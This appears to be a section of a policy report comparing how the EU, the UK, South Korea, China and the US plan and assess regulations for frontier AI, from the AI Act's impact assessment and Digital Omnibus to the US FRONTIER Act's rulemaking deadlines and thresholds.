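The Court can still strike down a rule for lack of evidence. In *Lithuania and Others v Parliament and Council* (2024), it struck down a requirement for lorries to return to their home base every eight weeks because legislators could not show that they had enough information to judge its effects. They had added the requirement during negotiations, so the Commission's impact assessment had not covered it.

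### The 2021 assessment and the models it missed

In its impact assessment for the original AI Act, the Commission compared five options, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI. It chose binding rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, with voluntary codes for other systems. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the first draft of the assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. It approved a heavily revised version in March 2021, a month before the Commission published the proposal.

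The assessment put a company's maximum compliance costs at about €10,000, according to Niestadt. In 2025 the Commission acknowledged that several of its cost estimates could be too low.

The bigger gap was in the assessment's coverage, because the rules for general-purpose models were added after it was written. The 2021 proposal regulated AI systems mainly according to their use, which is a poor fit for a model that can write software, answer medical questions and screen job applicants. The Council added general-purpose AI to its version in December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament added its own rules for "foundation models" in June 2023. Negotiators agreed on the "systemic risk" category and the threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023.

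The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment of these additions. The Council's version would have required the Commission to consult the public and carry out a detailed impact assessment later, before deciding how the high-risk requirements applied to general-purpose AI. The final Act replaced this step with duties that apply directly to developers.

In the 2016 agreement, Parliament and the Council promised to assess their own substantial amendments when they considered it appropriate and necessary. The European Commission reports that Parliament used to do this for some amendments but has stopped, and that the Council has never done it. So no institution had to compare a threshold of 10^25 operations with one of 10^26, or estimate how many developers each would cover.

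A developer could use the lorry judgment to argue against these rules. The two-month period for challenging the Act directly ended in 2024, but a company that the Commission fines can still argue in its own case that the underlying provision is invalid. Parliament and the Council would then have to show what evidence they had. They might well succeed, because courts give legislators wide discretion on technical questions, and the evidence does not have to come from a formal impact assessment.

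### How the EU can change the rules for frontier models

The AI Act lets the Commission add detail and make updates through several instruments, which differ in who can comment and who can stop them.

| Instrument | Use for frontier models | Consultation and assessment | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Changing the 10^25 threshold | National experts; usually four weeks of public feedback; impact assessment if the Commission expects significant effects | Parliament or the Council |
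| Implementing act | Setting procedures for fining developers | Committee of national officials; usually four weeks of public feedback on important drafts; same test for an impact assessment | A qualified majority of member states in the committee |
| Guidelines | Explaining which models the Act covers | Consultation if the Commission chooses; normally no impact assessment | Nobody outside the Commission |
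| Code of practice | Describing how to assess and reduce systemic risks | Open drafting process; no impact assessment | Nobody outright, but a developer can refuse to sign |

Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to change the compute threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep up with the technology. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can block the change but not rewrite it. Blocking it requires a majority of all members in Parliament, or a qualified majority in the Council, which is based on both the number of countries and their population. Four weeks of public feedback and three months of scrutiny add up to about four months, plus the time the Commission needs to prepare a draft.

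If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, some developers would no longer have to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission would need to do an impact assessment only if it considered the effects significant, and no outside body could overrule that judgment before publication. The Commission does not have to consult the public before it designates a single model below the threshold. The developer can ask it to reconsider, or sue.

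A committee of officials from the member states is the main check on an implementing act. Parliament can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers, but it cannot veto the act.

The guidelines, which the Commission issued in July 2025 after a month-long consultation, also set a threshold. They advise that a model generally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images from text or video from text. This figure helps determine which developers fall under the Act. Parliament or the member states could vote down a change to the higher threshold in Article 51, but the Commission set this one without a vote by either. Developers can dispute the guidelines in court, but most will probably follow them because the Commission also enforces the rules.

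The most detailed requirements for frontier developers are in the code of practice. Independent experts drafted it with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. They published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline and just over three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. The Commission and a board of national representatives then judged it adequate. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

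The drafting process was more open than most rulemaking, but nobody had to estimate the code's costs and benefits. The original Act let the European Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, which would have involved a vote by the member states. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed removing that power from the Act.

The same proposal listed 12 sets of guidelines in preparation and cut several of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts. The Commission has since reported giving lower priority to about 30% of the delegated and implementing acts planned for 2026. A shift from binding acts to guidelines makes the rules easier to update, but gives Parliament and the member states fewer chances to object.

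### The Digital Omnibus on AI

An omnibus is a single EU law that amends several others. The AI omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It also gave the Commission's AI Office more responsibility for systems built by the same company as the general-purpose model they use.

The European Commission published a staff working document instead of an impact assessment. It argued that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that it had no policy options to compare, but did not claim that the matter was too urgent for an assessment. The document explained the amendments, summarised consultations and estimated savings. As its title shows, the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) also covered a companion proposal on data and cybersecurity laws.

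The working document often drew on the 2021 impact assessment. That was reasonable for high-risk systems, which the assessment had studied. The assessment was less useful for the code of practice and other changes concerning general-purpose models, which entered the Act later.

The Commission held three earlier consultations that touched on simplification, which drew 718 responses, and a four-week call for evidence in autumn 2025, which drew 513. In a separate survey, 106 small and medium-sized businesses replied. Niestadt describes the consultations as quite brief. Most respondents to the call for evidence strongly supported simplification, but smaller businesses asked for guidance and support tools instead of changes to the law.

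The claim that there were no options to compare is hard to accept. The Commission wanted the start date of the high-risk rules to depend on when standards became available, with a final deadline. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, preferred fixed dates. Telecommunications companies wanted a full year after the standards were ready, and some civil society groups opposed reopening the Act at all. According to the National Law Review, the rules start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 under the final law, the dates the trade group had proposed.

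The proposal could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, Niestadt reports. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from a policy choice to end companies' duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they use. Governments and the Commission would promote AI training instead. A full impact assessment could have compared that saving with the possible harm from less well-trained staff, and with cheaper ways of keeping the duty.

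Industry groups generally welcomed the proposal. The European consumer organisation BEUC argued that it went far beyond targeted changes. EU data protection authorities supported its general aim but opposed the change to staff training and the removal of a duty to register some systems. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* (2026) objected that the wider package made substantive changes without a proper assessment of their impact.

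The Commission could have made a better argument for forgoing a full impact assessment, namely that it was short of time. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A full impact assessment might have delayed it past 2 August, leaving companies to comply without standards. But to argue urgency, the Commission would have had to explain why it had not started sooner.

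Legislators again added provisions of their own. White & Case notes that the final law bans further AI practices, which the Commission had not proposed. The full title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), shows that the law also amends a third regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, which the proposal did not amend. The new bans may be well justified, but the Commission could not have assessed them in its working document.

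### The Ombudsman's findings on urgent proposals

Six days after the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared four earlier proposals. The Commission had omitted impact assessments for all four, although nobody disputed that the proposals would normally have needed them.

| Subject | Reason the Commission gave for urgency | Record of the decision to skip the assessment |
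|---|---|---|
| Companies' duties on sustainability (2025) | Competitiveness and duties about to take effect | An email that gave no reason |
| Migrant smuggling, two proposals (2023) | Rising migration and the needs of the EU police agency | No written decision |
| Environmental rules for farmers (2024) | Protests, some of them violent | No written decision |

The Better Regulation rules allow exceptions for "political urgency" but do not define the term. The Ombudsman concluded that, under the Commission's interpretation, its leaders could declare almost anything urgent. US agencies that claim good cause for skipping public comment have to defend that claim in court, but the Commission faces no comparable routine test.

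When the Commission skips an impact assessment, it is supposed to publish an analytical document within three months. For the farming rules, the Commission took more than nine months, and legislators had adopted the law seven months before the document appeared. It had consulted the four main farming organisations but no environmental groups at that stage. For the sustainability proposal, it gave its departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment, although even its fast-track procedure allows 48.

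In April 2026 the European Commission listed factors for judging urgency, including crises, legal deadlines and the consequences of waiting. It promised to record exceptions and explain them publicly. But the list also includes a "political context creating a need for urgent action", which could allow much the same exceptions as before.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) closed the cases in June but called that factor too vague. The Ombudsman also warned that a three-month deadline may still be too late for an urgent law. The farming law, for example, went from proposal to adoption in two months.

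The April reform also creates a category of "targeted" proposals, which adjust an existing law without significantly changing its aims. The Board will review their assessments too, but it will make recommendations instead of giving a formal positive or negative opinion. The Commission could plausibly put its next amendment of the AI Act in this category. Such an amendment would get more scrutiny than the AI omnibus did, but the Board could not delay it as it has the tobacco laws.

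Critics disagree with the direction of the reform. Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) argues that it breaks with earlier reforms, which had steadily tightened the Commission's procedures. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Communication on a Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* calls for urgent procedures to remain exceptional and for legislators to assess their major amendments, including those they make in the final negotiations.

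The Commission told civil society groups in August that it intended to prepare more impact assessments, according to the European Environmental Bureau's *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* (2026). The Commission is still revising the detailed guidelines, so it is too early to tell whether it will.

### Do impact assessments change proposals?

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, found in *Impact Assessments in the EU Institutions* (2010) that assessments had helped the Commission design its proposals and had helped Parliament and the Council consider them. It also found that Parliament and the Council rarely assessed their own amendments, the same gap that later affected the rules on general-purpose models. The audit predates the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which began work in 2015.

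The Board has often demanded changes, giving negative opinions on roughly four in ten first drafts of assessments in 2016 and 2017. This is good evidence that departments had to improve their assessments, but weaker evidence that they changed their policies, because a department can add data and explain its reasoning better while proposing the same law.

There seems to be no reliable count of how often the Commission skips an assessment that its rules require. Counting every proposal that lacks an assessment would overstate the number, because minor proposals don't need one. The Commission's records are also incomplete. It told the Ombudsman that it had no standard format for recording exceptions when an urgent proposal had not gone through normal planning.

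The tobacco proposals and the AI omnibus suggest why a department might want an exception to the impact assessment requirement. The tobacco proposals, which have an impact assessment, have stalled after two negative opinions. The AI omnibus had no impact assessment and became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it.

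## What do the United Kingdom, South Korea and China show?

South Korea has a compute threshold for frontier AI in force, which its government set through a type of decree that must pass a formal significance review. In the United Kingdom and China, published plans did not lead to a law. The British government announced plans for binding rules on frontier developers in 2024 but had not introduced a bill by September 2026. China listed an AI law in two yearly plans and then dropped it, while its internet regulator issued AI rules that were never in those plans.

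### The £10 million test in the United Kingdom

British departments measure a regulation by its "equivalent annual net direct cost to business", the yearly average of what businesses directly pay minus what they directly save. According to the official guidance *Sending an options assessment to the Regulatory Policy Committee for scrutiny* (2025), a department must give Parliament a final impact assessment if this figure is a net cost or net saving of £10 million or more.

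Unlike the American test, the British test leaves out benefits to the public, so a rule that prevented many deaths but cost businesses £9 million would fall below the threshold.

The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), an independent body set up in 2009, checks the quality of departments' evidence. Under the flowchart in *Measures that require scrutiny by the Regulatory Policy Committee*, a measure goes to the committee only if its net cost to business is at least £10 million. A repeal that saved businesses £50 million a year would therefore need an assessment for Parliament but no independent scrutiny. Urgent measures can also go ahead without scrutiny, although the department must still log its information with the committee.

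The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Regulatory overview* for 2017–18 describes a new exemption for measures with a net cost or saving below £5 million a year. The government doubled the threshold to £10 million in its *Better Regulation Framework* (2023), and the Food Standards Agency's *Impact / De Minimis Assessments* (2026) still gave that figure in February 2026. British consumer prices rose by only about a quarter between 2017 and 2023, so most of the increase was real, and fewer rules need full analysis as a result. The US threshold, by contrast, has fallen in real terms.

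The 2023 reform also moved scrutiny to an earlier stage. Departments now send the committee a simpler analysis, called an "options assessment", once they settle on regulation as their preferred policy. Stephen Gibson, who chairs the Regulatory Policy Committee, wrote in its *15 Year Anniversary Review of the RPC* (2024) that earlier advice would better support decisions. In its first years, the committee commented on assessments that were already public, when ministers had less room to change course.

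One parliamentary committee raised a different concern, asking Gibson whether the new system would affect the quality or quantity of the information it received, according to a UK Parliament transcript. A higher threshold saves departments work on smaller rules, but members of Parliament then have less evidence about those rules when they vote.

No study seems to isolate the effect of raising the threshold, and the evidence on the wider system is mixed at best. In 2022 a House of Lords committee complained that departments often published impact assessments late, sometimes after Parliament had finished considering the legislation. In November 2024 the RPC rated the government's analysis of its Employment Rights Bill "not fit for purpose". A bad rating can embarrass ministers and give opponents arguments, but it can't stop a bill that the government wants, and this one became law in December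 2025.

In the United Kingdom, a frontier AI statute would need a full assessment even if it cost very little. According to the OECD's country profile *United Kingdom*, the 2023 framework requires one for provisions above £10 million and for any made through primary legislation (Acts of Parliament). Rules that a minister later made under the statute would need one only if they exceeded the threshold. A reporting duty that took developers 5,000 hours a year, like the one BIS proposed in 2024, would fall far below it.

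### The British frontier AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful AI models. After it won, the King read out the new government's programme for the coming session of Parliament in the King's Speech of July 2024. The speech said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of those models. The accompanying briefing described about 40 bills, but none was devoted to AI.

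The announcement therefore had little of what a regulatory agenda entry contains. It gave no date, named no responsible official, and did not describe what developers would have to do. Ministers at first suggested that a bill would follow within about a year. In June 2025 the British press reported that they had postponed the bill by at least another year, partly to combine it with new rules on AI and copyright.

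Members of Parliament have had to ask the government for updates. On 17 November 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked when the government would publish its consultation on AI legislation and when it would introduce a bill, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. In January 2026, another member asked the technology department for a timetable. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government "does not speculate on legislation" before future sessions and pointed to existing rules that apply to AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

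The emphasis had changed by 16 July 2026, when AI legislation came up in the Lords and the minister spoke of a "regulation for growth" bill that would help the country benefit from AI. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that she also cited the work of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute gives officials technical knowledge of frontier models but has no statutory power to make developers submit them for testing.

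The UK government's AI update of September 2026 still contained no frontier AI bill. In the same week, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, presented his own bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support the bill but was leaving open narrower measures aimed at national security risks.

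The government may have delayed the bill because it changed its mind about whether the law is a good idea, which it is entitled to do. But it never formally withdrew the plan or explained what had replaced it. An American agency that abandons a listed rule can mark it as withdrawn in the next Unified Agenda. In Britain, a company that started preparing for the bill in 2024 had to infer the change from two years of ministerial answers.

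### South Korea's review of important regulations

South Korea's Framework Act on Administrative Regulations requires a ministry to analyse the effects of a new regulation and submit it for review before adopting it. When the Ministry of Science and ICT wrote its AI decree, the Regulatory Reform Committee, which included officials and outside experts, conducted these reviews. The committee had ten days to decide whether a regulation was "important", based on its effects on people's daily lives and on social and economic activity. An important regulation then got a full review of up to 45 days, which could be extended once by 15 days. The committee could recommend changing or withdrawing the regulation, and the ministry had to comply unless it had a special reason not to.

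The Act does not set a monetary threshold. In practice the committee has treated a regulation as important if it meets any of several criteria:

- it costs 10 billion won (about $7 million) or more a year
- it applies to a million people or more
- it clearly restricts competition
- it is excessive or unreasonable by international standards

The British and Korean monetary thresholds are fairly similar to the American one relative to the size of each economy, though much lower in absolute terms.

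| Country | Yearly threshold | In dollars | Economy compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $100 million | $100 million | 1 |
| United Kingdom | £10 million | About $13 million | About 1/8 |
| South Korea | 10 billion won | About $7 million | About 1/16 |

The British threshold is the hardest to reach in practice, because savings for some businesses cancel out costs for others.

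South Korea's AI Basic Act was never subject to this review. The review covers bills and decrees that the government drafts, but members of the National Assembly introduced the bills that became the Act. The Assembly passed it in December 2024. It requires developers to identify and reduce risks from AI systems trained with compute above a threshold, which it leaves to a presidential decree. The ministry set the threshold at 10^26 operations and added conditions on how advanced and how risky a system is.

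The ministry unveiled a first draft of the decree on 8 September 2025, according to Min's opinion piece *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. It opened a revised draft for 40 days of public comment on 12 November, Asia Business Daily reported in *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. Comments closed on 22 December, and the Act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The decree took about four and a half months from its first public draft to take effect, whereas a significant US rule takes more than 16 months on average after its proposal.

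It is unclear whether the committee classified the decree as important, or what reasons it gave. The review appears to have been short. Only 31 days passed between the end of the comment period and the decree taking effect, and in that time the ministry also had to revise the text and get the cabinet's approval. A full 45-day review would have had to start before comments closed.

The compute threshold alone would probably not have met the criteria. If it had covered five developers, each would have had to spend 2 billion won a year (about $1.4 million) for the total to reach 10 billion. The ministry reportedly said in January 2026 that no existing model met all the conditions, so the immediate cost was close to zero. The threshold was also not unusually strict, since it matched California's and was ten times the EU's. But the decree also sets out duties to label AI-generated content and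 manage "high-impact" systems, such as those used in healthcare and hiring. Those duties apply to many more companies and could have made the decree as a whole important.

A rule that covers nobody when it is adopted is a difficult case for any test based on yearly cost. The committee could reasonably have found that the threshold imposed little cost in January 2026. If developers later trained models above it, their costs would rise without any new rule for the committee to review.

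Critics disagree about what a fuller review should have found. Min's title describes the Korean law as too weak. Kim and Omaar (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argue that the compute threshold, the labelling rules and the high-impact category create paperwork without making companies more accountable. These criticisms are compatible because a duty can be tedious to comply with and still do little to reduce risk. A significance test based on cost would detect the compliance burden more easily than the failure to reduce risk.

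The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, three weeks before the original version took effect. The ministry published matching changes to the decree on 21 May 2026, to take effect on 21 July, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The changes mostly promote AI use, for example by widening the groups whose access to AI the government has to consider and by helping AI products in public procurement. The Framework Act covers measures that restrict rights or impose duties, so changes like these leave much less for a regulatory review to examine.

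### The AI law in China's legislative plans

Each spring, China's cabinet, the State Council, publishes a plan of the laws it intends to send to the national legislature and the regulations it intends to issue itself. The plan names the drafting ministry for each item on its main list, but not for the less advanced projects on its preparatory list.

An AI law first appeared in the 2023 plan, which the State Council released on 6 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *New AI law in State Council Legislative Work Plan for 2023* (2023). The official annex, China's State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, puts it among 34 laws on the preparatory list. It appeared there again in 2024 and then vanished:

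| Plan | Release | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 June 2023 | Draft AI law on the preparatory list |
| 2024 | 9 May 2024 | Draft AI law on the preparatory list |
| 2025 | May 2025 | No AI law on either list; one sentence on advancing legislation for the healthy development of AI |
| 2026 | 11 May 2026 | No AI law on either list; a promise to speed up comprehensive legislation |

The 2024 date comes from the Chinese State Council's *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024). The 2025 plan, reproduced in ReConnect China's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), puts its sentence on AI in the paragraph about science, education and culture, not the one about national security. The 2026 plan, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), is more specific and mentions rules on data, computing power, algorithms and supply chain security,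 among other subjects. However, Xinhua's brief official summary of that plan, *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), does not mention AI.

The State Council gave no reason in the 2025 plan for dropping the law, but a legislative official had hinted at one in July 2024. In a speech on the thinking behind the law, Wang Hongyu, who directed a research office under the national legislature's standing committee, warned that too much concern for safety could make China lose its competitive position, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. He preferred to start by interpreting existing laws, authorising local experiments and quickly passing small laws on urgent problems. He also brought up Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which restricted early motor vehicles and which many people blame for holding back the British car industry.

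Geopolitechs concluded from the speech that China would not enact an AI law for at least two or three years. That forecast has been more accurate than the plans. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November 2026 that China still had no national AI law, although officials again promised to speed up work on one. Earlier in the year, a vice-minister of justice had promised faster "research" on comprehensive legislation, a stage that comes before drafting, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026).

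A place on the preparatory list is a weak sign that a law will soon advance. Of the 25 laws on that list in the 2025 plan, seven had moved up to the main list a year later. A telecommunications law was on the preparatory list in 2023, 2025 and 2026. The main list wasn't fully reliable either, since five of its 16 laws from 2025 were on it again in 2026. The AI law's lack of progress was therefore ordinary, and foreign observers who treated its first listing as a sign of imminent legislation read too much into it.

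A law can also disappear from the State Council's plan because it has reached the legislature. The State Council planned to submit a revised trademark law in 2025, and the revision is missing from the 2026 plan because the legislature already had it and lists it in a separate plan. The AI law had not reached the legislature when it disappeared, but a reader of the State Council's lists alone could not have told the two cases apart.

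Meanwhile, China regulated AI through rules made by individual ministries and agencies. The State Council's plans do not cover these rules, because they list only laws and State Council regulations. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, before the first plan to list an AI law came out. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) notes that the regulator and several other agencies then revised the draft heavily, and that the final version took effect on 15 August. Companies offering chatbots that could influence public opinion had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. These binding rules took effect about four months after the draft was published. They have been in force for more than three years, and China still has no comprehensive AI law.

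The Chinese regulator also published draft measures on digital virtual humans for comment on 3 April 2026, according to Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026), a monthly list of new Chinese rules. The State Council released its plan five weeks later, and neither list in the plan includes the measures. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes, covering subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars. The provisions set out how judges should apply existing laws and generally make liability depend on fault, according to Qazinform's *China issues first judicial rules for AI-related disputes*.

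The plans do not prevent the State Council from acting on unlisted subjects either. Each ends with open categories, including any project that the Communist Party's Central Committee or the State Council assigns. In 2026 these categories also covered laws urgently needed to develop "new productive forces", an official phrase for advanced industries that normally includes AI. A comprehensive AI law could therefore go forward without returning to a list.

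The Cyberspace Administration's drafts have been a better guide to a company's next obligations in China than the State Council's plans, because the drafts contain the proposed text and the regulator has usually finalized them. The plans are more useful as a record of how the leadership's priorities change.

### International standards for planning

The OECD, whose 38 members include the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea but not China, encourages both procedures. In its 2012 recommendation on regulatory policy, it asks governments to match the depth of an impact assessment to the importance of the rule. It also surveys members on whether they publish lists of planned laws and regulations. The recommendation is not binding, and a member that ignores it risks at most a poor score.

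The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since July 2020, goes further by requiring each country, under Chapter 28, to publish an annual list of the regulations it reasonably expects to propose or adopt within the next 12 months. Each entry should include a short description, an official to contact and, if available, a timetable. It should also identify the affected sectors and any significant effect expected on trade or investment, if known. The chapter also encourages the three governments to use impact assessments for regulations whose cost or impact exceeds a threshold that each government sets for itself.

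The United States uses the Unified Agenda to meet the trade agreement's requirement to publish a list every year. The Trump administration skipped two editions but probably did not breach the agreement, because it still published one in 2025 and one in 2026.

Only the three governments can enforce chapter 28. A government can take a dispute to a panel only over a "sustained or recurring" failure to comply, so one late list or one missing rule would not be enough. If it won and the two sides could not agree on a remedy, it could withdraw trade benefits of equivalent value. No government appears to have brought such a case. A Canadian AI company that lost money because of an unlisted American rule would have to show a pattern of unlisted rules and persuade its own government to start a dispute.

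The chapter also excludes non-binding guidance and measures concerning military or foreign affairs functions. The United States could argue that its controls on AI chips fall under the military and foreign affairs exclusion. A domestic rule requiring developers to report or test their models would be harder to exclude, so Canada and Mexico have reason under the agreement to expect advance notice of it.

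## What procedures do current US frontier AI bills set, and what could be added?

The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier AI, would require notice and comment for every rule made under it and give officials 180 days to write the most important ones. It does not set a significance test or require officials to publish a regulatory agenda, so both would still depend mostly on executive orders.

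Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the same day. Trahan has since begun rewriting it, but the July version is the only full text available at the start of December.

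### The rulemaking section

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office calls this power "narrow", which is fair because the Under Secretary could make rules only on listed subjects. New York's new AI office, by contrast, has a general power to implement the RAISE Act.

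Section 3 requires three sets of rules within 180 days of enactment:

- minimum requirements for the frameworks in which large developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks
- licensing and oversight of independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would assess the largest developers
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger further duties

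It also sets procedures for keeping the law up to date:

| Provision | What it secures |
|---|---|
| Notice and comment for every rule | Developers and the public can respond to a draft, and a court can check the agency's reasons |
| Deadlines of 180 days | A court can order the Under Secretary to issue a late rule |
| Yearly review of the framework rules | Officials have to reconsider them regularly |
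| Review of coverage thresholds every two years | The Under Secretary must publish a decision and the basis for it |
| Power to raise thresholds but not lower them | Only Congress can extend the law to smaller models or developers |
| A 180-day wait before a new threshold applies | Everyone affected gets advance notice |

Under the first of these, AI rules would have to follow section 553, from which the Commerce Department's chip controls are exempt.

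Section 553's exemptions would still apply, including the one for good cause. The Under Secretary probably couldn't skip public comment just because the 180 days were running out. A federal appeals court held in *United States Steel v. EPA* (1979) that a statutory deadline alone was not good cause. The D.C. Circuit was more lenient in *Petry v. Block* (1984), where Congress had allowed only 60 days for complicated changes to a children's food programme.

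The Under Secretary must publish the result of each threshold review, but not of the yearly review of the framework rules. People outside the department might therefore not find out if officials reviewed those rules and left them unchanged. The bill doesn't require any periodic review of the licensing rules or the criteria for modifications.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill sets three tiers of developer, and those in a higher tier also have all the duties of the lower tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" one also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" one, the thresholds rise to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

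The Under Secretary could raise any of these figures, but would have to aim for the level that best covers the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, considering inflation, training costs, and advances in algorithms and hardware.

Some of those factors are reasons to raise the threshold. Inflation, for example, gradually pushes smaller companies above a fixed revenue figure. But better algorithms are usually a reason to lower it. Suppose a model with a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2027, and better methods halve that requirement every year. By 2029 a developer could train an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. The Under Secretary could not lower the threshold in response, and the published review would not have to mention the problem, because the bill provides only for considering whether an increase is warranted.

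There is a reasonable case for the restriction. A company below the threshold can plan without worrying that an official will bring it under the law, and an agency that can only narrow its own reach is less likely to lose a lawsuit over whether it has exceeded its powers. But the restriction fits poorly with the 180-day wait. Companies need time to prepare when a threshold falls, but when it rises, the wait only subjects them to six more months of duties that officials have already decided are unnecessary.

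Raising a threshold could also create a gap that new state laws could not fill. The July text would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers of any size. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 would fall outside the federal law, and states could not impose similar new duties on its developer.

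### What the bill leaves to executive orders

Section 3 contains no significance test, so Executive Order 12866 would determine how much analysis each rule needed. The framework and licensing rules would probably count as significant, if only because they would be new.

The agenda would depend just as much on the president, because the Regulatory Flexibility Act does not cover rules that affect only large companies, such as developers that have spent at least $1 billion. The Act might cover the licensing rules if they affected a substantial number of small auditing firms.

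An executive order can't override a statute, so the ten-for-one order couldn't prevent the Under Secretary from issuing the three required sets of rules. The order could still affect later updates, which the bill leaves to the Under Secretary's judgment. Stricter requirements for safety frameworks might need ten repeals. A rule that raised the compute threshold would count as deregulatory, so it would need no repeals, and OIRA would aim to review it in 28 days. The order would make the law easier to loosen than to tighten, although Congress had not chosen that.

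### What happens if the rules are late

The 180-day deadline would leave only 50 days to draft the proposal, read the comments and revise the text. Two OIRA reviews of 50 days each and a 30-day comment period would take up the other 130.

A late rule could delay some duties but not others. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework a year after enactment even if the Under Secretary had not finished the minimum requirements, because the bill itself lists what a framework must cover. But very large developers would not have to hire a verification organisation until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on the work, which cannot happen until the licensing rules exist.

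Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the first licence came three months after the rules. The second column uses a delay of 508 days, the average Wu cites for significant rules that miss a deadline.

| Event | Rules on time | Rules 508 days late |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary issues licensing rules | August 2027 | January 2029 |
| First verification organisation gets a licence | November 2027 | April 2029 |
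| Large developers must publish frameworks | March 2028 | March 2028 |
| Very large developers must hire a verification organisation | November 2028 | April 2030 |

The ban on similar state laws has no such delay. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects to this because the market for outside assessments would take years to set up. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI audits, praised the strong auditing provisions and the narrower limits on state laws than in an earlier draft.

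Congress could meet ARI's objection by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement applied. But developers would then have to follow several sets of rules for an uncertain period, which the Under Secretary could prolong by working slowly.

### An office with no budget of its own

The July text creates the Under Secretary's office in one line of its definitions section. It authorises no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire technical experts. The Under Secretary can charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them, so the fees could not pay for writing rules or reviewing safety reports.

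Critics doubt that such an office could do its job. The 180 days would start at enactment, before the Commerce Secretary had appointed anyone to run the office. The Under Secretary would then have to recruit staff, write three sets of rules, and set up systems to receive reports of safety incidents, all at the same time.

The earlier version of the bill had more generous provisions. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), dated 2 June and published by Trahan's office, would have given most of the same work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the government. The draft authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, let the center pay technical experts more than the usual federal scale, and allowed it to collect fees for more purposes.

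The office's lack of a budget may be easier to fix than its lack of experience. Congress normally provides money through separate spending laws and could fund the office that way, though the spending law might not pass until well into the 180 days. The Commerce Secretary could also move staff from the center, but that would leave fewer people to test models.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order applies to one developer, so it would follow the procedures in Section 8 rather than the requirements for notice and comment, significance tests and agendas.

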